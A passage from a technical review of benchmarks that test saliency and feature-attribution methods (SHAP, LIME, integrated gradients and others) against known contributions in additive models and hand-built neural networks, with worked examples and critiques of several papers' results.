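Here $D_j$ is the set of inputs that term $j$ uses, and $x_{D_j}$ are their values. The term contributes $C_j=f_j(x_{D_j})$ to the output. The true answer is now a list of terms with their contributions, instead of a map with one value per input. A term with a single input is a main effect, and a term with several is an interaction effect.

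Curved terms cause little trouble as long as each has only one input. For example, the term $x^2$ contributes 4 when the input is −2. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, Shapley values and removal of the input all give 4, but the gradient is −4 and gradient times input is 8. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, criticise an earlier test for using gradients as the truth, because the gradient can be negative when the contribution is positive.

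A term such as $e^x$ equals 1 when $x$ is 0. That 1 is part of the term's listed contribution, but a method that measures change from a zero baseline leaves it out. The tester has to correct for such constants before comparing the method's results with the listed contributions.

### One product, several answers

When a term has two inputs, the model no longer determines a single score for each input. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) gives a product as the standard example and notes that "interaction" refers to how a model combines its inputs, not to a correlation between them.

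The model $f = x_1 + x_2x_3$ outputs 7 for the input (1, 2, 3). Relative to a baseline of zero, the first term contributes 1 and the joint term contributes 6, but nothing in the model determines how to divide the 6 between $x_2$ and $x_3$.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Removal of one input, gradient times input | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
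| Adding the inputs in the order 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Partial dependence, if the inputs vary independently around zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As with the simpler product $x_1x_2$, removal counts the joint term twice, so the scores total 13, while the output is 7. With a product of three inputs, removal would count the term three times. If the inputs are added one at a time, whichever of the two in the joint term comes last gets all 6. Averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 3.

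The equal split holds only for the zero baseline. With a baseline of 1 for both features, the Shapley values are 2 for $x_2$ and 3 for $x_3$.

Partial dependence keeps one input at its actual value and averages the model's output over the other inputs' values in a dataset. When $x_2$ is fixed at 2 and $x_3$ averages zero, their product also averages zero, so the method misses the largest term in the model.

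Larger comparisons are consistent with this example. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) found that partial dependence, Shapley, gradient-based and distilled explanations describe the non-additive parts of a model differently. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) warns that every major family of attribution methods can mask interactions.

A tester can resolve this by defining the true score. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small test models, defines it in one of its tests as the change in output when a feature is set to zero. By that rule, 6 and 6 would be correct here and the Shapley values would be wrong. A tester can also ask for an explanation that doesn't divide the output among the features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies additive neural networks whose terms can combine any number of features,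 and looks for minimal sets of features that are sufficient for the prediction.

### Comparing groups instead of single inputs

Carmichael and Scheirer avoid dividing the joint term. Their algorithm, MatchEffects, links a term of the model to a score from the explanation method whenever the two share an input. Terms and scores linked directly or through others form a group, and the tester compares only the total of the group's terms with the total of its scores.

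In the example, $x_1$ forms one group, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ form another. The true totals are (1, 6). Shapley values match these totals, while removal gives (1, 12). The comparison checks only the group totals, because the model doesn't determine how the 6 is divided between $x_2$ and $x_3$. Any division of the 6 therefore passes, including 0 and 6 or 100 and −94.

Groups can grow quickly. If a model contains both $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_3$, all three inputs belong to the same group. In the extreme case, one group contains every input, and an explainer gets a perfect result if its overall total is right.

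Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add a second number that measures how closely the explainer's parts resemble the model's terms. For each link, they divide the number of shared inputs by the number that appear on either side, then average these values within each group and then over all groups. In the example, the first group scores 1 and the second ½, so the result is 0.75. If the model had only one term with all three inputs, the result would be ⅓, a sign that a perfect match meant little.

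The explainers also report their scores in different units. LIME fits its coefficients to standardised data, so Carmichael and Scheirer convert them back to the original scale and multiply each by its feature's value. SHAP measures scores relative to the average output instead of zero, so they add the average true contribution of each term in the group to the SHAP score.

With this second correction, exact Shapley values would pass the test on every additive model, provided hidden features are filled in from a background dataset, as SHAP does. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its terms. For each term, the inputs it doesn't use get a Shapley value of zero, and the values of the inputs it does use add up to the term's value minus its average. Adding the average back gives exactly $C_j$, however many inputs interact. Any error in SHAP's results here must therefore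 come from estimating the Shapley values or the averages, not from how SHAP divides an interaction.

### The models and the explainers

Carmichael and Scheirer randomly generated 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 features each. Up to 95% of a formula's features had no effect on its output. The terms used operations such as squares, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Interactions combined two or three features by multiplication, division, or taking their minimum or maximum. The feature values were random numbers between −1 and 1.

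One of their example formulas is

$$x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+\frac{x_4}{x_1}.$$

The logarithm equals $\log|x_1|+\log|x_4|$ wherever it is defined, so it is a sum of two main effects, even though it is written like an interaction. The list of terms can therefore depend on how someone writes the formula. Matching removes the ambiguity in this case, because every term belongs to the same group either way.

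They also fitted models to four real datasets: Boston house prices, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, FICO credit applications and a reduced version of the MNIST handwritten digits. For the first three, they used a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve or surface for each term, and a neural network with a separate small network for each term. They chose the terms at random. For the digits, they used a convolutional network in which each term covered two pixels.

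The five explainers were partial dependence (PDP), LIME, SHAP, MAPLE and SHAPR. MAPLE fits a local linear model and uses a random forest to determine which data points count as similar. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features.

Carmichael and Scheirer measured the error between the true and explained group totals with Euclidean distance and cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The same error can look large on one measure and small on the other. For the removal scores in the example, (1, 12) against (1, 6), the Euclidean distance is 6 but the cosine distance is only 0.003.

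### Errors on generated and fitted models

On the generated formulas, the errors of all five explainers tended to grow with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors under both distance measures. The relative order of LIME and MAPLE depended on which measure was used.

After Carmichael and Scheirer discarded 16 invalid formulas, SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the models, PDP for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. Some explainers failed because they changed inputs to values where the formula was undefined, and others because they ran out of memory or time. LIME's error appeared to fall as the number of features rose because, among the large models, it succeeded only on the simpler ones.

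The Euclidean distance grows with the number of features partly because it adds up squared errors without averaging them, so it rises with the number of groups even if the error per group stays the same. LIME also drew 5,000 samples whether a model had 2 features or 1,024.

SHAP's error grows with interactions, and a likely cause is the way the experiment summarised the background data. It used a set of cluster centres, which preserves the average of a linear term but not, in general, that of a curved or interacting one. Exact Shapley values would have no error, so the explanation that the product example might suggest does not apply.

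The 2023 follow-up paper reports the same experiments and gives more detail on interactions. For the example formula above, Carmichael and Scheirer report that SHAP's average cosine distance from the truth was 0.492. The gap widened sharply as one of the features approached zero. Because all the features the formula uses are in one group, exact Shapley values with slightly wrong averages would be off by the same amount everywhere. The widening gap therefore points to a problem in the computation, perhaps because $x_4/x_1$ has no upper limit as $x_1$ approaches zero.

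The fitted models gave the following average cosine distances. SHAPR could not run on the two datasets with categorical features.

| Data | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Additive curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | Additive curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
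| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO | Additive curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's lead is very large, but the comparison favours it because the correction gives it the true average of each term, which LIME and MAPLE don't get. PDP values also contain an offset, the average of all the other terms, which the published corrections do not remove. The correction can't account for SHAP's whole lead, because SHAPR gets the same correction and still does worse. SHAPR may do worse on real data partly because it can credit a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with another one.

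Most of these models also contained few interactions. For all explainers except MAPLE, the measure of resemblance between terms and scores was about 0.98 on Boston and 0.97 on COMPAS, so nearly every group held a single feature. On MNIST, where every term combined two pixels, the measure was 0.5 and SHAP had its largest error. The interactions may not be the only reason for that error, because the digits also had 120 pixels, far more inputs than the tabular datasets had.

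Averages can hide serious mistakes about individual features. The Boston data include a variable based on the proportion of Black residents in each town. For the neural network, Carmichael and Scheirer compared the true effect of this variable with each explainer's version, and divided the typical error by the range of the middle half of the true contributions. The result was 0.13 for SHAP, 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE, which did not detect the effect at all. Someone who relied on MAPLE would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored a variable based on race. SHAP also gave some contributions the wrong sign in its worst explanation of a digit.

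### Classifiers whose log odds are sums

Many common classifiers output a probability, which is not a sum of terms. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, get around this by explaining the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of a class divided by the probability of the alternative. For logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\neg c\mid x)}=w_0+\sum_i w_ix_i,$$

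so feature $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$, as in the summation model.

Features that add on the log-odds scale can interact on the probability scale, so the choice of output matters. Suppose the intercept is zero and two features each add 2 to the log odds. The log odds are then 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. Removing either feature alone lowers the probability by only 0.10, although the two together raise it from 0.50 to 0.98.

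Naive Bayes is a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. If it models each feature with a normal distribution, its log odds are also a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\neg c\mid x)}=\text{constant}+\sum_i\log\frac{\mathcal N(x_i\mid\mu_{c,i},\sigma_{c,i})}{\mathcal N(x_i\mid\mu_{\neg c,i},\sigma_{\neg c,i})}.$$

Each term depends on only one feature and compares how typical that feature's value is of the two classes. The term is usually curved, because the logarithm of a normal density is a parabola.

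Rahnama and colleagues trained both classifiers on 20 tabular datasets and applied LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) to the log odds. LPI replaces a feature's value with its values from other data points and averages the change in output. They mainly measured the rank correlation between the true scores and the scores from each explanation method, ignoring signs. The table shows averages over the datasets.

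| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The results varied widely between datasets. SHAP ranged from −0.30 to 0.90 on logistic regression, and LIME from −0.26 to 0.91 on naive Bayes. They also varied between data points in the same dataset. LPI came first on average, which surprised Rahnama and colleagues because it doesn't try to divide the output into parts that add up. By cosine and Euclidean similarity, LIME came first. (The paper swaps the labels of these two measures between tables, but LIME leads on both.)

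These correlations are low for such simple models. For a weighted sum of standardised features, which have mean zero, exact Shapley values equal $w_ix_i$ and LPI gives $-w_ix_i$, so both should rank the features perfectly when signs are ignored. Categorical features explain part of the shortfall, because Rahnama and colleagues encoded them as columns of zeros and ones, whose means are not zero. But all four features in the banknote dataset are numerical, and SHAP still reached only 0.90 and LPI 0.78 on logistic regression, so something else in the experiment must also have lowered the scores.

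The baseline also helps explain why SHAP did so much worse here than in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments. Rahnama and colleagues compared SHAP's scores directly with the terms, without adding back the averages. In naive Bayes, a term's average is generally not zero, so even exact Shapley values would differ from this ground truth.

Preprocessing had a similar effect. When Rahnama and colleagues scaled the features to between 0 and 1 instead of standardising them, the rank correlation on logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15 for LIME and from 0.55 to 0.17 for LPI, although the classifiers predicted about as well as before. On naive Bayes, LPI stayed at 0.63 and LIME rose to 0.64. They do not establish why preprocessing mattered so much for only one of the models.

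A possible explanation is that rescaling changes the true scores in logistic regression but not in naive Bayes. After standardisation, a feature at its average value contributes nothing to logistic regression. If the same value becomes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it contributes half the feature's weight, and the intercept changes to compensate, so the predictions can stay the same. In naive Bayes, rescaling a feature changes both densities by the same factor, which leaves the terms unchanged. This does not explain why SHAP stayed at 0.40 on logistic regression.

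*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) expands the study to 40 datasets and adds linear regression. It reports that LIME and SHAP pass on linear regression but frequently fail on logistic regression and naive Bayes. This time, LIME and SHAP were more accurate than LPI overall. Rahnama's summary of the work, *Evaluating local explanations with MIAS*, defines a pass as an average rank correlation above 0.7.

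The log odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum, like the output of a linear regression, and these explainers use only the function's outputs. The form of the function therefore cannot explain the difference in results between linear and logistic regression. The failures must come from something else that differed between the two experiments, such as the datasets, the fitted weights or the way the software calculated the log odds.

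## Networks whose weights are set by hand

Weighted sums and most additive models have no hidden layers, so they cannot be used to test how a saliency method handles units whose output no longer changes with their input, or signals that cancel inside a network. A plain sum also cannot be used to test Grad-CAM, which needs a convolutional layer, or guided backpropagation, which differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units. Some researchers therefore built complete neural networks and chose every weight themselves. Saliency methods can be applied to such a network as to any other, but the tester knows which rule the network follows.

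Training a network on artificial data would be less work, but the tester would not know which rule it had learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show this in *AttributionLab* with a network they trained on two images. Each image had one object in the centre and a smaller one at the edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when only the edge objects were visible, but did no better than guessing when only the central objects were. A saliency map that marked the central objects would have matched the design of the data but not the rule the network had learned.

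Two images are an extreme case, and more varied data would rule out many shortcuts. Researchers still combine designed data with trained networks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and assumes that the network's decisions depend on the shapes, because the backgrounds do not predict the class. It is reasonable to expect the network to ignore the backgrounds, but it might use only part of a shape, such as the corners of a square.

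### Saturation in a single unit

Saturation already made the methods disagree on the capped four-pixel sum. To see why, take

$$y=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$$

at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. This is 1 minus the unit $\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$ from the first section, so the scores have the same sizes but the opposite signs.

The inputs sum to 2, which is past the kink at 1, so both gradients are 0. Removing either input leaves the output at $\min(1,\,0+1)=1$, so removing one input at a time also gives each a score of 0, although together the inputs produce the whole output.

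Whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 0.5. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 each, because the derivative with respect to each input is 1 on the first half of the path from the baseline and 0 on the second half.

### Counters and automata that read strings

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four LSTMs that classify strings of letters or brackets. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory, which units called gates can erase, update or pass on. Hao set the weights so that this memory held either counters or the state of an automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state as it reads.

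| Task | What the memory holds | Expected map |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more a's than b's? | One counter, which goes up for a and down for b | Scores of about equal size, with opposite signs for a and b |
| Does the string contain a, then later b (or b–c, c–d, d–c)? | Seven counters | Scores only for letters in such a pair |
| The same | The state of an automaton | The same |
| Which closing bracket must come next? | A stack of the brackets that are still open | Highest score for the last open bracket |

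All four networks solved their tasks perfectly. Hao derived the expected maps from the tasks instead of calculating contributions from the weights, so the maps show which symbols should get a score, and sometimes its sign, but not its exact size.

Hao tested the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Every method failed on at least one network. Only gradient times input and integrated gradients succeeded completely, and only on the counting task.

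Some failures on the counting task have simple causes. Each letter enters the network as two numbers, (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b. The derivatives with respect to these two numbers are equal and opposite. Hao added them together for each letter, so the gradient map was zero everywhere even though the derivatives were correct. Occlusion got the signs right but not the sizes. In the string aaabb, hiding an a lowers the score by 0.43, while hiding a b raises it by only 0.30, because the output function flattens as the counter grows.

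Layer-wise relevance propagation gave no score to an opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's, such as the first four letters of aabbb. The counter returns to zero after such a stretch, so the method has nothing to pass back to those letters. When Hao made the gates less extreme, so that the counter no longer returned exactly to zero, the share of test strings with this fault fell from 99.8% to 0.2%. At that point the network's accuracy had dropped to 90.1%.

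The two networks for the letter-pair task classify every string in the same way, but their saliency maps were very different. In aacb, either a is enough to form a pair with the b, so on the counter network, occlusion and gradient times input gave both a's a score of zero, as in the saturated unit above. On the automaton network, hiding a letter resets the memory to its starting state, which erases the record of all earlier letters. In acb, hiding the c therefore leaves only the b, and occlusion gives the c a score even though a and b form a pair without it.

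Hao also repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter of a string until no pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
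| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated gradients went from nearly optimal to nearly random even though the classifications did not change. The method was also sensitive to the scale of the weights. Hao compared versions of the counter network whose counting steps differed by less than 0.001 and got visibly different maps. In Hao's view, this undermines the idea that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation.

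However, the versions are nearly identical only on real strings. Integrated gradients also runs the network on fractions of a letter along its path, and there it was explaining different functions. At a tenth of a letter, for example, the counting step gives 0.66 in one version and almost exactly 1 in another.

On the bracket network, all three gradient methods returned blank maps because the large weights saturated the units. For integrated gradients, the blank map must be a numerical error, since the scores should add up to the difference between the outputs for the string and the baseline, which is not zero. The network's output probably changes within such a short part of the path that a limited number of steps misses it. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best, marking the matching bracket whenever there was one.

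### Logic gates in an image classifier

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a convolutional network from three kinds of logic gate. Each unit adds up its inputs and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

| Gate | Sum before clipping |
|---|---|
| A and B | $x_A+x_B-1$ |
| A or B | $x_A+x_B$ |
| not A | $1-x_A$ |

The "or" gate is the saturated unit from the worked example. The convolutional layers detect small patterns and combine them into "concepts" of 6 × 6 pixels. The later layers check where in a 3 × 3 grid a concept appears. One class requires a concept at two particular positions, another requires it at exactly one of the two, and a third requires it to be absent from four positions.

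Brandt and colleagues compute the true map by tracing influence backwards from the class score. "And" and "not" gates pass their full influence to each input, while an "or" gate divides it among its active inputs. At the bottom of the network, the researchers multiply the influence by the weights of the pattern detectors and the pixel values. For negative contributions, they use 1 minus the pixel value.

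These rules do not match any one standard definition of a contribution. For "A and (B or C)" with all three active, they give (1, ½, ½). Shapley values and integrated gradients both give (⅔, ⅙, ⅙), and removing one input at a time gives (1, 0, 0). Brandt and colleagues divide every map by its largest absolute value, which turns the Shapley values into (1, ¼, ¼), so a method that calculated Shapley values exactly would still lose points.

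They compared 14 methods with two main metrics. Completeness, their version of recall, is 1 minus the mean absolute error over the pixels that truly contribute. Compactness, their version of precision, is roughly the share of the map's total score that falls on those pixels. They calculated both separately for positive and negative contributions:

| Method | Compactness, positive | Completeness, positive | Compactness, negative | Completeness, negative |
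|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| RISE | 0.01 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Scoring positive and negative contributions separately shows that SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation often gave negative scores to pixels that did not lower the output. It also produces some misleading figures. Grad-CAM gets a perfect negative compactness because it returns no negative scores. Although it therefore identifies no negative contributions, it scores higher on them than guided backpropagation, 0.59 to 0.52, when Brandt and colleagues average compactness and completeness.

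They noticed that the RISE maps seemed to have an offset, which they could not explain. The upward shift that RISE produces on a summation model is a likely cause. On this network, such a shift would spread most of the score over irrelevant pixels.

Grad-CAM takes its scores from the last convolutional layer, so it marked every copy of a concept in the image, including copies at positions that the later layers ignore. This error could only appear in a network with several stages.

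None of the 14 methods fully explained the class that depends on a concept being absent. Brandt and colleagues argue that the saliency map should show where the concept is missing. Integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot show this where the pixels are black.

### Counting coloured pixels

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues designed both the network and its images, so they knew the effect of every input in the test. The main task is to name the most common colour among four patches on a dark grey background.

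The network recognises a colour by checking three whole numbers, its red, green and blue values. The basic part tests whether a number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x-i)-\max(0,x-i-1)\big).$$

For whole numbers, this is 1 if $x>i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ gives 1 only when $x=N$. Another unit adds the three checks, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to zero, so it outputs 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matches for each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities.

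The true map gives 1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background. The locations and signs follow directly from the rule, but the pixels have effects of equal size only on the counts, not on the winner's probability. If three of the colours have 100, 98 and 50 pixels and the fourth has fewer, removing a pixel of the second colour raises the winner's probability from 0.88 to 0.95, while removing one of the third has almost no effect.

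To imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues also added channels that respond to any colour outside the designed set and connected them at random to the counting layers. Even black is outside that set, because the background colour is (20, 20, 20).

The maps were scored by precision, recall and the $F_1$ score, which combines the two, and a method failed if its $F_1$ was below 0.5. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the background colour. For integrated gradients, part of this success is automatic, because every background pixel then equals its baseline and gets an attribution of zero. Precision is therefore guaranteed to be perfect if all four patches count as relevant.

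LIME's result depended on which program divided the image into superpixels. It failed with Felzenszwalb and passed with Quickshift and SAM. At a threshold of 0.6, it would have passed only with SAM. Grad-CAM passed when Zhang and colleagues looked only for positive contributions and blurred the true map to allow for the method's coarse output.

DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with ideas from Shapley values, identified the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it cannot reliably determine the direction of a contribution. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because they ran DeepSHAP only with the black baseline, which had also caused integrated gradients to fail.

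They also used the known network to check the insertion and deletion tests, which need no true map. They ranked eight methods by $F_1$ and by each test, then compared the rankings. With the channels for unfamiliar colours, they report rank correlations with $F_1$ of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, against 0.42 and 0.61 without them. The ranks printed in their appendix instead give −0.36 and −0.19 with the channels, and 0.76 and 0.67 without. In both sets of values, agreement is lower when the network has the channels, but the two cases are not directly comparable because one $F_1$ ranking uses only positive contributions and the other uses all relevant pixels.

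### One behaviour per test

*XAI-Units* is named after the unit tests of software engineering, which check one function of a program at a time. Each of its hand-built networks isolates a single behaviour and comes with a matching dataset. (Its image and text tests use trained networks.) Most of the true maps come from setting features to zero and recording how the output changes. The table shows the mean squared error of six methods on four of the networks.

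| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Cancellation | "Or" gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.352 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

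All six methods were perfect on the weighted sum, as the formulas predict. A version of LIME that penalizes large coefficients had a small error of 0.005.

In the cancellation test, one feature can switch off the effect of another. For example, $\max(0,\,x-3c)$ is 0 when $x=2$ and $c=1$. The benchmark removes $c$ first, which raises the output to 2, and then $x$, which lowers it back to 0. The true scores are therefore 2 for $x$ and −2 for $c$.

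Integrated gradients gives zero to both inputs. It handled the saturated unit because its path began where the unit still responded. Here $x$ and $c$ grow together from zero, and the total inside the brackets is negative along the whole path, so the unit never switches on. The blank map still passes a completeness check, because the output is 0 at both ends of the path.

The exact Shapley values, 1 and −1, are closer to the true map but still count as wrong. Their squared error is a quarter of the blank map's in this example and was about a third in the benchmark, so the definition of the true map, rather than a bad estimate, probably causes much of the remaining error.

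The interaction test also penalises exact Shapley values. Suppose $x$ has a weight of 1 when a switch $c$ is 0 and 3 when $c$ is 1. With $x=2$ and $c=1$, the output is 6. The benchmark removes $x$ first this time, which gives $x$ all 6 points and $c$ none, whereas Shapley values give $x$ 4 points and $c$ 2.

Integrated gradients matched the benchmark's answer exactly, but this too depends on how the network implements the switch. The formula $x(1+2c)$ gives the same output as the network whenever $c$ is 0 or 1, yet integrated gradients then assigns 4 to $x$ and 2 to $c$. As with Hao's networks, the attributions differ because the functions differ at fractional inputs that never occur in the data.

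KernelSHAP and direct sampling both estimate Shapley values, but on the "or" gate KernelSHAP had an error of 0.352, against 0.010 for direct sampling. Most of this gap must be estimation error, because KernelSHAP's regression would recover the Shapley values exactly with enough samples, however non-linear the network. *XAI-Units* instead attributes KernelSHAP's large errors to fitting a linear model to a non-linear network.

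Another test covers features whose zero value carries meaning, such as a heart rate of 0. According to *XAI-Units*, a good method should give such a feature a non-zero score. But its formula for the true map measures how much the output changes when the feature is set to zero, so a feature that is already zero gets a true score of zero. The perfect results of integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP on this test therefore do not show that they can explain a meaningful zero.

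The discontinuity test measures how much a saliency map changes when the input changes slightly, using functions such as $\max(0,\,x-100)$, whose slope jumps at $x=100$. Sampled Shapley values were the most stable on the hand-built network, with a maximum change of 0.825, compared with 1.896 for integrated gradients. A stable map can still be wrong, and the test has no true map to compare against, so it doesn't measure how close a map is to known contributions.

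The benchmark's most practical result was the discovery of a fault in Captum, a widely used library of saliency methods. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should attribute nothing to them, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Captum applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, whereas the original method applies it to the scores before the softmax. Moving the step to the scores reduced the error to zero. The fault might also be relevant to the sign errors in *AttributionLab*, where Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, on the softmax output.

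### Which methods fail on which behaviour

| Behaviour | Methods that failed | Methods that did better | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several inputs, each sufficient | Gradient times input, occlusion | Integrated gradients | Hao, *XAI-Units* |
| One input cancels another | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Sampled Shapley values | *XAI-Units* |
| Abrupt switches in memory | All gradient methods | Occlusion in part; layer-wise relevance propagation on brackets | Hao |
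| Evidence from absence | All 14 methods, at least in part | None | Brandt and colleagues |
| Unsuitable baseline | Integrated gradients, occlusion | The same methods with the right baseline | Zhang and colleagues |
| Negative contributions | Guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients | Brandt and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |

Integrated gradients has the best record on networks built from simple gates, and it comes first in the benchmark of Brandt and colleagues. It fails where the network's output stays flat along the path from baseline to input, or where the baseline is itself a meaningful input. Sampled Shapley values are more robust to cancellation, but they need many runs of the network, and only *XAI-Units* tested them. An overall ranking of methods would depend mostly on which behaviours the benchmark includes.

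### The objection that hand-set weights are artificial

A trained network rarely stores a rule in a few units with round-number weights, so a saliency method's failure on a hand-built network may be weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary use. All four works address this problem in some way.

Zhang and colleagues answer mainly with a logical argument. Developers usually claim that a method works on a whole class of networks, and one counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, although passing the test does not prove it. The argument holds only if the hand-built network belongs to that class, since almost any method will fail on a sufficiently strange network. Zhang and colleagues therefore used ordinary convolutional layers, and one of their models has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. They also set some of the counting weights at random and calculated the rest so that the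 count stayed correct. They concede that the result still does not fully resemble a trained network.

Brandt and colleagues added weights that act as noise, and they accept that they gave up realism to get a known answer. They argue that designing a dataset that forces a network to learn the intended rule would be harder than setting the weights by hand. Earlier research found that trained LSTMs naturally learn to use their memory for counting, which gives Hao's counter networks some independent support. The bracket network, whose very large weights caused the blank gradient maps, comes with no such evidence.

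*XAI-Units* replies that only a hand-built model guarantees the intended behaviour, and that cancellation and interaction also occur in real applications. It also reports results for ordinary networks trained on each tabular dataset. Most methods had larger errors on the trained networks, partly because those networks had not learned the rules perfectly. In the cancellation test, however, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on the trained one. *XAI-Units* suggests that training had spread the cancellation over many units, so fewer signals were cut off completely. If so, the hand-built network exaggerated a real weakness of integrated gradients.

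## Whether the known contributions are the right answer

On some hand-built networks, the benchmark counted exact Shapley values as wrong only because it defined a contribution differently. This problem also applies to a weighted sum. Anyone can read off its terms, but the formula does not determine what "importance" means.

### Three correct answers for one linear model

Suppose a model estimates the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, as 3 times the floor area in square metres minus 4 times the travel time to the centre in minutes. The estimate is 130 for a flat of 50 square metres, 5 minutes from the centre. It is 76 for the average flat in the data, which has 52 square metres and is 20 minutes away.

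| Definition of importance | Question | Area | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | What would one more square metre or minute do? | 3 | −4 |
| Weight times value | Which terms make up the estimate? | 150 | −20 |
| Weight times difference from the average | Why is the estimate above average? | −6 | 60 |

All three rows are correct, although they differ on which input matters more and even on whether the area raises or lowers the price. A tester who accepts only one of them as the true map will give low scores to methods that measure something else. If weight times value is the ground truth, gradient times input has a cosine similarity of 1, the plain gradient 0.70, and Shapley values with the average flat as baseline −0.23. If the same methods are tested on the same model with the difference from the average as the ground truth, the Shapley values score 1 and gradient times input scores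 −0.23.

The first two definitions also depend on how the data is recorded. Recording travel time in hours instead of minutes changes its weight from −4 to −240, while weight times value stays at −20 and weight times the difference from the average stays at 60. Weight times value depends instead on where the scale has its zero.

### A shift that changes the map but not the output

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built an argument on this weakness. They compared two networks that give the same output for every image, although one receives the pixel values with a constant added. A correction to the constant terms, or biases, in the first layer cancels the shift. If a unit has weights $w$ and bias $b$, and the shift is $m$, the new bias is

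$$b' = b - \sum_i w_i m_i.$$

For example, let the original model be $2x$, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. If someone records the same images on a scale from −1 to 0, the corrected model is $2x+2$.

| For a white pixel | Original model, $2x$ | Shifted model, $2x+2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 | 0 |
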